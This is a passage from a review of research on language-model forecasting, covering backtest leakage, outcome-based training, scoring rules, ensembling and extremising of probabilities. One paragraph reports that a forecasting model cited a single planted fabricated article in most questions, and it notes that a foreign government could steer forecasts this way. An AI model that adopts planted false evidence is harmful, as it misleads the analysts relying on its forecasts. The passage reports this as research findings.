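Five of the six models did better on geopolitics than overall. Most of the 34 geopolitics questions probably resolved the same way, so the better scores don't necessarily mean that geopolitics is easier to forecast. Even Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024 that did worse than a constant base-rate forecast over all the questions, scored 0.149 on geopolitics. If 15% of the geopolitical events happened, always saying 15% would score 0.128, better than every model in the table except Opus 4.1. Li and colleagues do not give base rates by category, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the models knew about geopolitics.

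A calibration figure for geopolitics would be even less informative, because on 34 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with forecasts spread like those of Opus on KalshiBench would have an ECE of roughly 0.17 by chance.

### Following a war as it unfolded

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* uses fewer questions to study one conflict in depth, the war that began with Israeli and US strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. For each of 11 points in time from 27 February to 6 March, the researchers gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash only news published before then. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the researchers did not filter out repetition or conflicting reports. They asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check, such as whether Iran was likely to retaliate, and five broad ones about the course of the war. Each prompt asked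 for an analysis followed by a probability, which two researchers extracted by hand.

The models based their forecasts more on incentives and material constraints than on official rhetoric. On the eve of the strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the US military build-up had made it hard to back down, because Washington would lose credibility if it withdrew without major concessions. Once the strikes began, models predicted that Iran would aim at military targets despite its leaders' threats of unlimited retaliation. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on political signals among many actors. Over the 11 points in time, their accounts shifted from rapid containment towards a long war of attrition.

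In one early result, all the models treated US strikes as imminent when asked about strikes. When the researchers asked separately whether Washington might prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave great weight to reports of progress in talks in Geneva and rated the diplomatic course more likely than Claude did. Claude's two answers were more consistent with each other. An analyst can check for such inconsistencies before anything happens by asking for the probabilities of competing outcomes and seeing whether they are compatible. This can reveal probabilities that cannot all be right, but it cannot show that they are calibrated.

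The praise for the models' reasoning deserves some caution. The researchers already knew that war had broken out when they read and classified the responses, which makes arguments that war was coming look wiser. They also chose the turning points and questions in retrospect, partly from interviews about what people remembered most vividly. A model can infer from a question about disruption in the Strait of Hormuz which developments turned out to matter, even if it can't infer this from the news articles.

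The probabilities are hard to score because several questions ask whether something "could" happen or is "likely". If a model answers "90%" to "Is Iran likely to retaliate?", the figure may be the chance of retaliation or the model's confidence that retaliation is more likely than not. The researchers gave each event at least a week to occur, and they warn that events that have not happened yet may still happen. They therefore treat the numerical results as secondary to their reading of the arguments.

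### How test designs can mislead

Backtests are cheaper and faster than live tournaments, but it is hard to exclude events that a model saw in training. Li and colleagues intended all events after 30 June 2025 to fall outside the training data of their four Claude models. But according to their own list, Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026. At least 480 of the 1,152 questions they treated as unseen by that model had resolved before then.

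The leak seems to have done little harm here, since Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions. Memory did affect other results. On events from before 2025, all four Claude models did better on heavily traded questions, which the press presumably covered more, than on lightly traded ones, but on later events they did worse on the heavily traded ones. According to research reviewed in the conflict study, telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because the model still doesn't behave as if it were ignorant.

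Backtests of systems that search the web, such as the AIA Forecaster, can also leak answers through the search results, which may include a page updated after the event or a later article that mentions the outcome. Readers cannot tell from an overall score how often this happened, and the leaked answers make the system look more accurate and better calibrated at high confidence than it will be in use.

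Linked outcomes make a test smaller than it looks. If $n$ questions concern the same crisis and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 42 questions about the Iran war are worth about three. Prophet Arena's 72,136 markets come from only 1,367 events, an average of 53 per event, and a single winner can settle dozens of them. Metaculus reduces the weight of some related questions in its contest between bots, but weights all the questions shared with the professionals equally.

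Testing more models does not solve this problem, because they tend to forecast the same events badly. In the Polymarket study, the squared errors of different Claude models on the later events had an average correlation of 0.75.

Few tests have enough questions on any one subject to measure performance on it, even when the total seems large enough. In spring 2026, FutureEval's 99 shared questions came from 17 categories, or about six per category. Parity with professionals therefore applies to a broad mix of questions, including ones on car deliveries, petrol prices and company share offerings. Systems could still be considerably worse than professionals at forecasting wars and treaties.

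The scores also cover only questions that resolved. Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions in the spring season, and Nel removed contracts with ambiguous rules. Many of the remaining questions have short deadlines, so the scores are weak evidence of how well systems forecast conditional questions or those with deadlines many years away.

A sample of questions that have already resolved can be biased even if the rules for resolving them are clear. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various governments will fall within two years, and 20 of the governments do, spread evenly over that period. After one year, ten questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" before the deadline. A model that gave each government a 20% chance of falling was well calibrated, but its forecasts would look far too low on the resolved questions. If a developer corrected the model using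 those ten cases, its forecasts would become too high. It is safer to choose questions by their deadline and wait until all of them have resolved.

### Why tournaments do not identify the best calibration method

The winning entries are systems with several components. Cassi's breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning before producing a final forecast. Most winning bots in Metaculus's contests average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval*. Winners also used more sources of information, about 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the other bots. A good score does not show how much of the performance came from better research, a stronger model or the final adjustments to the forecast.

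Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring season and received 58 responses. It tested whether 33 features of the bots correlated with their scores, and no correlation remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the highest correlation (0.42), but makers who chose the newest model may also have put more work into the rest of their bots. The makers disagreed about whether extremising and similar corrections helped.

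The eight pairs of bots that differed only in their amount of reasoning are a better example for such comparisons. A developer could enter the same system twice, with the same research, model and questions, and submit raw probabilities in one entry and corrected ones in the other. Any consistent difference in score would then be due to the correction.

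## Backtests of models trained on the outcomes of world events

The winning systems in those tournaments mostly use general-purpose language models and add research and adjustment steps. Several teams have instead trained the model itself on the outcomes of past events. Their models forecast better in backtests, partly because they are better calibrated. It is much less clear that the gain extends to coups and wars.

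### The training loop

The recipe has five steps, though the details vary between teams.

1. Collect questions with known outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Other teams have language models write questions from dated news.
2. Pick a date before the outcome and freeze the evidence available then, such as news headlines published before that date.
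3. Have the model forecast the question several times, usually between four and 16.
4. Score each forecast against the outcome, usually with the Brier score.
5. Compare each score with the average of its group. Training makes the reasoning behind better-than-average forecasts more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question about a ceasefire four times, with forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Training pushes the model toward or away from each forecast by an amount equal to that forecast's reward (its negative Brier score) minus the average reward of the four.

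| Forecast | Push if the ceasefire holds | Push if it fails | Average push if the true chance is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | –0.115 | +0.185 | –0.01 |
| 60% | –0.025 | +0.075 | +0.01 |
| 70% | +0.045 | –0.055 | +0.01 |
| 80% | +0.095 | –0.205 | –0.01 |

Whichever way the question resolves, the forecast of 50% or 80% earns the biggest reward. The two forecasts nearest the true probability earn more only on average over many similar questions, and that advantage is much smaller than the effect of a single outcome. This noise mattered a great deal in the coin-toss experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. One training run came close to the results of training on the true probabilities, while another, which differed only in how the coins had landed, came closer to a run with no useful feedback.

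The same thesis therefore also trained models on the market prices of 512 heavily traded questions. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, and a developer doesn't have to wait for the event. But a model trained this way learns to copy the market, including its mistakes. *We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* switched from prices to real outcomes for this reason and reports much larger gains. However, the backtest had only 100 questions, and the research tools had changed too.

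A model trained on outcomes can memorise them. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in chronological order. When they repeated questions, the model overfitted severely.

### Why the Brier score trains more stably

Both the Brier score and the log score are proper, but the forecasting company Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), Mantic tentatively attributes this to the Brier score's limited range, which makes the updates vary less. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores only 0.02 worse than a forecast of 1% under the Brier score, but 2.3 worse under the log score. A few confident forecasts that turn out wrong can therefore dominate a round of training with the log score.

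A developer can cap the log penalty instead. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by scoring every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Training then worked nearly as well as with the Brier score, which fits Mantic's explanation. However, the capped score is no longer proper, because a model gets its best expected score by stating 0% for any event with a chance below about 0.27%. That could matter for a forecast of a coup next month in a stable country.

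The choice of score does not guarantee calibration. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) write in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that this kind of training degrades calibration in practice, even though the Brier score rewards honest forecasts in theory. One known cause is the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When one of Turtel and colleagues' models was trained with this step, 39% of its forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0 or 100%, compared with 8% without the step. Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison and found that the division mainly harmed calibration and had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right.

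### An early result from Polymarket

In May 2025, Turtel and colleagues reported results for a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on up to 10,000 real questions and about 100,000 synthetic ones. They tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. They kept only test questions originally due to close by the time they built the dataset, which avoids the bias towards early "yes" outcomes.

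| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with a related method (ReMax), seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained versions were significantly better than the untrained model (p < 0.001 for each). The lead over o1 is less certain because it is statistically significant only for the version that combines seven forecasts, and combining forecasts tends to lower the Brier score even without training. The market was clearly better than every model.

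The ECE figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that better calibration accounts for about a sixth of the improvement in the Brier score. The calibration term in the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, which fell from about 0.008 to 0.004, while the total score improved by 0.025. Calibration's share could be somewhat larger because the gaps between forecasts and outcomes vary in size across bins. The rest of the improvement probably comes from better telling likely events from unlikely ones, and perhaps from fewer malformed answers, which count as forecasts of 50%.

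Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary system generated the synthetic questions, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

### Mantic's experiment

Mantic, which builds forecasting systems and enters them in tournaments, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A language model pipeline wrote about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", covering August 2024 to December 2025. Research agents gathered information on each question and summarised it in a prompt, which stayed fixed during training. For the question of whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, for example, relevant information includes reports on the military build-up in the Caribbean and statements by President Trump.

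The model then used a special tool to describe several scenarios, giving each a weight and a distribution over when the event would occur. Suppose it gives 40% weight to a scenario in which talks collapse and fighting has a 50% chance of starting by June, and 60% to one in which talks continue and that chance is 5%. The forecast for fighting by June is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 23\%$. The same scenarios give a forecast for fighting by December, which can't be lower than the one for June.

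Mantic tested the model on yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus contest for bots held in the second quarter of 2025. The measure was the baseline score, a rescaled log score:

$$100\,(1 + \log_2 p),$$

where $p$ is the probability given to what actually happened. Always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous contest, would have scored 22.3.

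Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8 points, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That gain is comparable to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. The research and the scenario tool together helped more than training alone. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the 38.6 points that the untrained model scored with them. Mantic removed both at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

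The post on Thinking Machines' site gives no error bars, so readers can't tell how much of the 7-point rise might be due to chance. The lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which Mantic calls marginal, is no evidence that the trained model is better. The post also advertises a training service that Thinking Machines sells and Mantic used.

A more serious problem is that the test questions come from the middle of the period that the training questions cover. A model rewarded for correct forecasts about late 2025 could learn facts, such as who won an election, that help it answer questions about spring 2025. The post describes the test questions as unseen but reports no check for such leaks. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on questions later than the training questions.

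Mantic did not report calibration separately either. The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily, so some of the 7 points could come from less extreme forecasts. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities on past questions would show how many of those points this simple correction can recover.

### Training a model to search

In Mantic's setup, the model can learn to use evidence better but not to find it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) included search in the training. Their model could run up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data, while filters removed anything from after the forecast date. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones, without showing it the market price.

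The trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256, with missing answers counted as 50%. Afifi and colleagues present this as beating a frontier model at about 5% of the cost, but they give no confidence intervals. If scores vary between questions as they did in Turtel and colleagues' test, and the two models' errors are about as correlated as those of the Claude models on Polymarket, the standard error of the difference is about 0.01, or five times the difference. The trained model's larger lead of 0.007 on the 104 questions where the market was least certain could also easily be due to chance.

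Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, who would score 0.250. The market scored 0.189. The questions were deliberately hard, limited to those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but we can infer little about forecasting skill from a tie at this level.

The evidence for better calibration is stronger. ECE fell 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07, so the true proportional improvement may be larger. The model also answered nearly 100% of the questions after training, up from 79%, so the two ECE figures don't cover quite the same questions. But calibration improved by a similar proportion in two other versions of the experiment, one with the market price visible and one without search. The improvement was largest without search, at 39%, so better calibration does not seem to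 depend on learning to search.

One transcript shows how erratic the search could be. Asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, the trained model began with old news and lowered its estimate from 15% to 8%. It then found an April 2026 article about current negotiations and raised its estimate to 75%. It submitted 20% after finding that the rules required Trump to attend in person. No such meeting took place. Claude Opus 4.5 had estimated 35%, and the market probability was 11%.

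### AlphaBet and the value of better evidence

Ye and colleagues also trained search and forecasting together, but tested the two abilities separately. Their method, AlphaBet, uses *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past events with the news available on each date. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 Polymarket events, with about four forecast dates per event. The test covered 230 events from March to May 2026, most with several possible outcomes. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2. Giving every option equal probability scores 0.771.

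| Model | Brier score | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.685–0.777 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.619–0.714 | 47.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.574–0.677 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 0.573–0.675 | 50.0% |

AlphaBet's improvement over the untrained model clearly exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, but its difference from Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not. The intervals do not include variation between training runs, and a second run might have scored better or worse. Some of the gain was also possible without training. The untrained model scored 0.671 when it had to keep an explicit record of its beliefs and Ye and colleagues averaged four runs.

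Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. It improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This is promising for warning, where early forecasts matter most. Using several dates also provides more training examples from scarce events, though all the forecasts for one event share a single outcome.

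Ye and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of finding better evidence from the effect of using evidence better. They saved the articles that each agent had found, gave those articles to models without search tools, and asked the models for forecasts.

| Model making the forecast | Untrained agent's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
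| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

AlphaBet's articles improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06. All these differences are statistically significant. So about a fifth of the gain in this test came from better evidence, and the rest came from turning evidence into probabilities better.

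That second part reflects both better calibration and better ranking of the outcomes, and the last column suggests that calibration accounts for a large share of it. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than it would have by giving every option the same probability, which is a sign of overconfidence. AlphaBet scored about the same as equal probabilities. Its advantage of 0.035 there may come largely from reduced overconfidence, and is more than half as large as its advantage with articles.

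AlphaBet remained well behind the market. Its probability for the outcome that occurred was, on geometric average, about two thirds of the market's. *Forecast-Dojo* reports that the market outperformed all the agents tested there. Ye and colleagues work at Georgia Tech and Amazon, and the paper does not promote a forecasting product.

### What stated probabilities leave out

A model whose stated probabilities improve with training may already have held better ones internally. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for them in a model's hidden states, also called activations. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained on forecasting questions with short free-text answers, such as where a court hearing will take place. Its stated probability is therefore answer confidence. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads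 the activations, to predict whether each answer would turn out to be correct.

The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Its stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50%. The probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758, so its lower ECE came from rescaling the confidence rather than from extra information about which answers were right.

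The comparison also favours the probe, because Sarfati and colleagues fitted it to known outcomes but did not correct the stated confidence. The two ranked answers equally well, so an ordinary correction of the stated confidence might have worked as well as the probe. In their test on mathematics problems, a corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143) for the model trained with DCPO.

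In GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special forecasting training, the probe outperformed the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691. The gap remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed responses whose reasoning had already stated a probability. Forecasting training may teach a model to express distinctions it already makes internally, but this comparison is between different models, and the study didn't test the idea directly.

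The probe's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar questions. On the question set closest to world affairs, which was based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for the stated confidence. Both errors would be too large for an analyst who needs to choose between "likely" and "very likely".

Better calibration also does not protect a forecast from bad evidence. Sarfati and colleagues added one fabricated article to the material for each of 489 questions. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it in 81% of cases, and accepted it without mentioning it in another 2.5%. A foreign government could therefore move such forecasts quite easily by planting false reports.

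Tiwari works at Eternis, which makes the forecasting model. Sarfati works at Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback.

### From market questions to coups and wars

Training might still fail to help on live questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that most claims of parity with the best humans rest on backtests whose results large live tests have not reliably reproduced. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* reports mixed results from a live test, in which a developer trained OpenAI's o4-mini and entered it in a Metaculus contest in autumn 2025. The trained model averaged –0.7 baseline points on yes-or-no questions, against 2.4 for a simpler bot, but did better than that bot on numerical questions (14.6 against 9.3). The developer warns that the sample was small.

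The choice of training questions is a bigger concern for intelligence work. Afifi and colleagues excluded every question with a market price below 10%, which would remove most questions about coups and invasions. Half of AlphaBet's training forecasts came eight days or less before the event closed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Polymarket's topics reflect its users' interests and that their news archive is limited to English. None of the four training studies reports a separate score for geopolitics.

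Turtel and colleagues simulated bets against the market and found that nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. On questions priced near 0% or 100%, their best model did no better than chance. Rare events usually have such extreme prices, if a market covers them at all, so the gains may not extend to them.

The Brier score adds to the problem because it hardly penalises errors among small probabilities. Stating 5% for a coup with a 2% chance worsens the expected score by only 0.0009. The Brier score makes training stable, but it puts less weight on rare events than the log score does.

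Having a language model write thousands of extra questions about coups would not give a developer more coups to train on. The events must also come after the model's original training data ends, which often leaves only a year or two of history. If 1,000 such questions each have a 2% chance of resolving "yes", about 20 will, and several of those may concern the same coup. A model may learn from this that coups are rare, but it can hardly learn which governments are most at risk.

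## Backtests of averaging and rescaling forecasts

Training on outcomes requires access to a model's weights, which most users of the strongest models don't have. They can still ask the model the same question several times, average the answers and rescale the result to correct a known bias. In backtests, averaging helps fairly reliably. Rescaling has improved some forecasters but not others, and it made at least one slightly worse.

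### Averaging several runs

Suppose a model forecasts the same question $K$ times. Write $p_k$ for the forecasts, $\bar p$ for their average and $y$ for the outcome. Then

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(p_k-y)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The Brier score of the average forecast equals the average Brier score of the runs minus the variance of their forecasts. So the average forecast always scores at least as well as the runs do on average, but averaging doesn't help when the runs agree, even if they are all wrong.

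Averaging can still score worse than the best single run. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had a model forecast five times whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The site did not. The five forecasts averaged 57%, which scores 0.32, slightly better than the runs' average score of about 0.36. But one run had forecast 28%, which scores 0.08. Only that run took into account that the site used static map images, which take years to update, and the four higher forecasts pulled the average up.

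*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from averaging on 498 questions from ForecastBench. A single run of the system scored 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. By the formula above, the runs on a question typically differed from their mean by six or seven percentage points. The median of the ten runs (0.1138) and a mean that left out the highest and lowest forecasts (0.1142) did about as well.

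Averaging more runs brings quickly diminishing returns. If the variance between runs is $\sigma^2$, averaging $K$ runs lowers the expected score by $(1-1/K)\,\sigma^2$, so five runs give 80% of the possible gain and ten give 90%.

Averaging several runs of a model helps less when the runs vary less. Murphy's forecasting agent keeps a running summary of its evidence and its current probability while it searches. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, this summary cut the standard deviation between runs on market questions from 9.4 points to 3.0, and the forecasts also became more accurate.

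Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities makes little difference to accuracy, but it reduces the effect of technical failures. If four runs give 95% and a fifth crashes and defaults to 50%, the ordinary mean falls to 86% and the log-odds mean only to 91%. Such defaults also make a system's forecasts look more cautious than those its model actually produced.

### Averaging different models

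Different models should make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of one model. Correlation reduces the effective number of forecasts, just as it does for questions. Ten equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 are worth only about 1.3 independent ones. Two with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 1.5, so averaging two dissimilar forecasts can improve accuracy more than averaging ten similar ones.

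In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (September 2026), Peng, Luo and colleagues asked whether two weaker models could match the strongest one available. They arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, with the models in each group having answered the same ForecastBench questions, and tested all 1,121 pairs in which both models were worse than the best in their group. They learned a weight for each model on half of the questions and scored the weighted sum on the other half.

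In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model. But Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from their test scores, whereas a user has to choose a pair before seeing those scores. With learned weights, 28% of all pairs matched or beat the best model, and with a simple mean only 6% did. Pairs more often beat both of their own members, 96% of the time with learned weights and 66% with a simple mean. At least one pool of three models matched or beat the best model in 12 groups, but with larger pools the number fell back to 11.

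The gains were clearer in finance than in politics. The best models in the politics groups had Brier scores of 0.075 to 0.111, compared with 0.210 to 0.247 in finance, so pooling had less error to remove in politics. The lower scores probably reflect how predictable the political questions were more than skill at politics.

Matthew Aitchison and others at Mantic, the forecasting company whose training experiment appears in the previous section, have also studied which models to combine. According to Peng and colleagues, they found that a model's value to an ensemble depends on more than its own accuracy. Leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so adding a somewhat weaker model that makes different errors may help more. In the contests between bots, the median forecast of all 274 entrants did much worse than the median of a selected ten, which suggests that a larger ensemble isn't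 necessarily better.

An ensemble can also include a market price. On 1,610 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111. The best mixture gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106.

### Formulas for rescaling

Averaging leaves shared errors in place. If a forecaster's 75% forecasts come true 87% of the time, the remedy is to change the number. Platt scaling does this with a straight line in log-odds:

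$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the forecasts, and the intercept $b$ moves them all up or down. Extremising usually means $a>1$ and $b=0$. Applied to several forecasts at once, it multiplies their average log-odds by a factor $d$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

This is the same as averaging the log-odds and then applying Platt scaling with $a=d$ and $b=0$.

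A popular factor for multiplying the log-odds is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, which Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed in 2022 on theoretical grounds. For example, a forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying its log-odds by $\sqrt3$ raises the odds to the power 1.73, which gives 6.7 to 1, or 87%. On the US scale, that changes "likely" to "very likely".

| Forecast | US term | After multiplying the log-odds by √3 | US term |
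|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost no chance | 0.1% | below the scale |
| 10% | very unlikely | 2% | almost no chance |
| 30% | unlikely | 19% | very unlikely |
| 60% | likely | 67% | likely |
| 75% | likely | 87% | very likely |
| 90% | very likely | 98% | almost certain |

Four of these six forecasts move to a different term and one falls outside the scale, so an agency that adopts the factor without evidence would change many of its judgments. Moving a forecast from 75% to 87% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 81% of the time, the midpoint between the two numbers.

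Isotonic regression, the method inside Venn-Abers prediction, chooses a function $f$ to minimise

$$\sum_i\left(y_i-f(p_i)\right)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(p)\le f(q)\ \text{whenever}\ p\le q.$$

Suppose a model has made 20 forecasts each at 60%, 70% and 80%, and 11, 10 and 17 of the events happened. The frequencies are 55%, 50% and 85%. Because the events given 70% happened less often than those given 60%, the method merges these two groups into one group of 40 forecasts with 21 events. It then replaces both 60% and 70% with 52.5%, and 80% with 85%. With little data, the new probabilities can reflect chance, such as one unlucky week for the 70% forecasts.

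None of these corrections can improve a ranking. If a model gives a stable government a higher chance of falling than a fragile one, any increasing function of its forecasts keeps them in that order. Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression can change the ranking only by creating ties.

### Why an average may need extremising

The average of perfectly calibrated forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two analysts have independent pieces of evidence that each triple the odds. Both say 75%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%, so the average of 75% is too low, and the right factor for rescaling its log odds is 2. If both analysts have read the same report, 75% is correct and the right factor is 1. Ten runs of one model that search the same news sites are closer to the second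 case.

The example depends on starting from even odds. If the event has a base rate of 10% and each piece of evidence again triples the odds, both analysts say 25%, and the two pieces together justify 50%. Extremising by $\sqrt3$ would move 25% in the wrong direction, to 13%. The forecasts should move away from the base rate $r$, not from 50%. Platt scaling can do this with an intercept of $b=(1-a)\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, but the fixed factor has no intercept. In most forecasts of coups and invasions, the base rate is low and the evidence raises the probability above it.

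### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster comes from an AI laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, built by default on OpenAI's o3, independently search the news and each give a probability. A supervisor agent reviews their reasoning, and a final step multiplies the log-odds by $\sqrt3$.

Alur and colleagues argue that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. They describe a model that gives 60% when the true chance is 85%, and one that gives 95% for a certainty because "unexpected things might happen". They suspect that training on human feedback causes this, and they found that changing the prompt did little to help.

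The supervisor tries to settle disagreements between the agents. It lists the points on which they differ, checks them with its own searches, such as a search for a base rate, and proposes a new forecast with high, medium or low confidence. The new forecast replaces the mean of the ten forecasts only if its confidence is high.

| Way of combining ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No combination | 0.1199 |
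| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Simple mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with its own searches | 0.1125 |

Most of the improvement from 0.1199 to 0.1125 comes from averaging, since the simple mean alone scores 0.1140. A model that reviewed the forecasts without running new searches did worse than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers.

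The supervisor's remaining advantage of 0.0015 looks fragile. On the prediction-market questions, the system scored slightly better without the supervisor (0.1242) than with it (0.1258). In Murphy's preliminary tests on later ForecastBench questions, a similar supervisor did worse than a simple mean.

The next table gives the Brier scores for the rescaling step. For each question in the middle column, Alur and colleagues fitted the correction on all the other questions in the benchmark. For the last column, they fitted it on a separate set of forecasting questions that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024.

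| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremised log-odds average | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed factor lowered the score by 5.6%, almost as much as a factor fitted to the benchmark itself. A factor fitted on the other question set kept only about half of the gain, although both sets consist of forecasting questions. Isotonic regression lost nearly all of its gain when transferred the same way, as one would expect, because it follows the details of its data. Some corrections fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to another did even worse.

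Alur and colleagues write that they applied the factor to the simple mean, but the corrected score in the table, 0.1076, is also the score of their complete system, which includes the supervisor. Either the supervisor does not improve the score once the forecasts are rescaled, or the corrected score already includes the supervisor's effect. If it does, rescaling accounts for 0.0049 of the improvement instead of 0.0064.

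Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on these questions. The system was slightly behind them before rescaling and slightly ahead afterwards, but neither gap is large enough to show which is more accurate. The system stayed ahead when Alur and colleagues also rescaled the superforecasters' forecasts.

That last comparison also casts doubt on their explanation of hedging. The best factor for the superforecasters was 1.72, almost exactly $\sqrt3$, and training on human feedback can't explain that. The reason may be the pooling effect, since their forecast for each question was a median over about eight people. Another possible reason is that, according to Murphy, ForecastBench includes types of question that nearly always resolve the same way, such as whether a country's conflict events will increase tenfold (about 0% "yes") or whether a swimming record will stand (99%). Extremising improves a forecast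 of 10% on the first type or 90% on the second.

Leaked answers would also make extremising seem more effective, because a forecast of 85% looks far too cautious if the model's input already revealed the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Even when they replaced every heavily suspect forecast with 50%, the score worsened by only 0.6%, so leaks probably explain little of the gain. They also ran the system on live questions, and on the 64 that had closed within days, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

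### The same factor on a newer model

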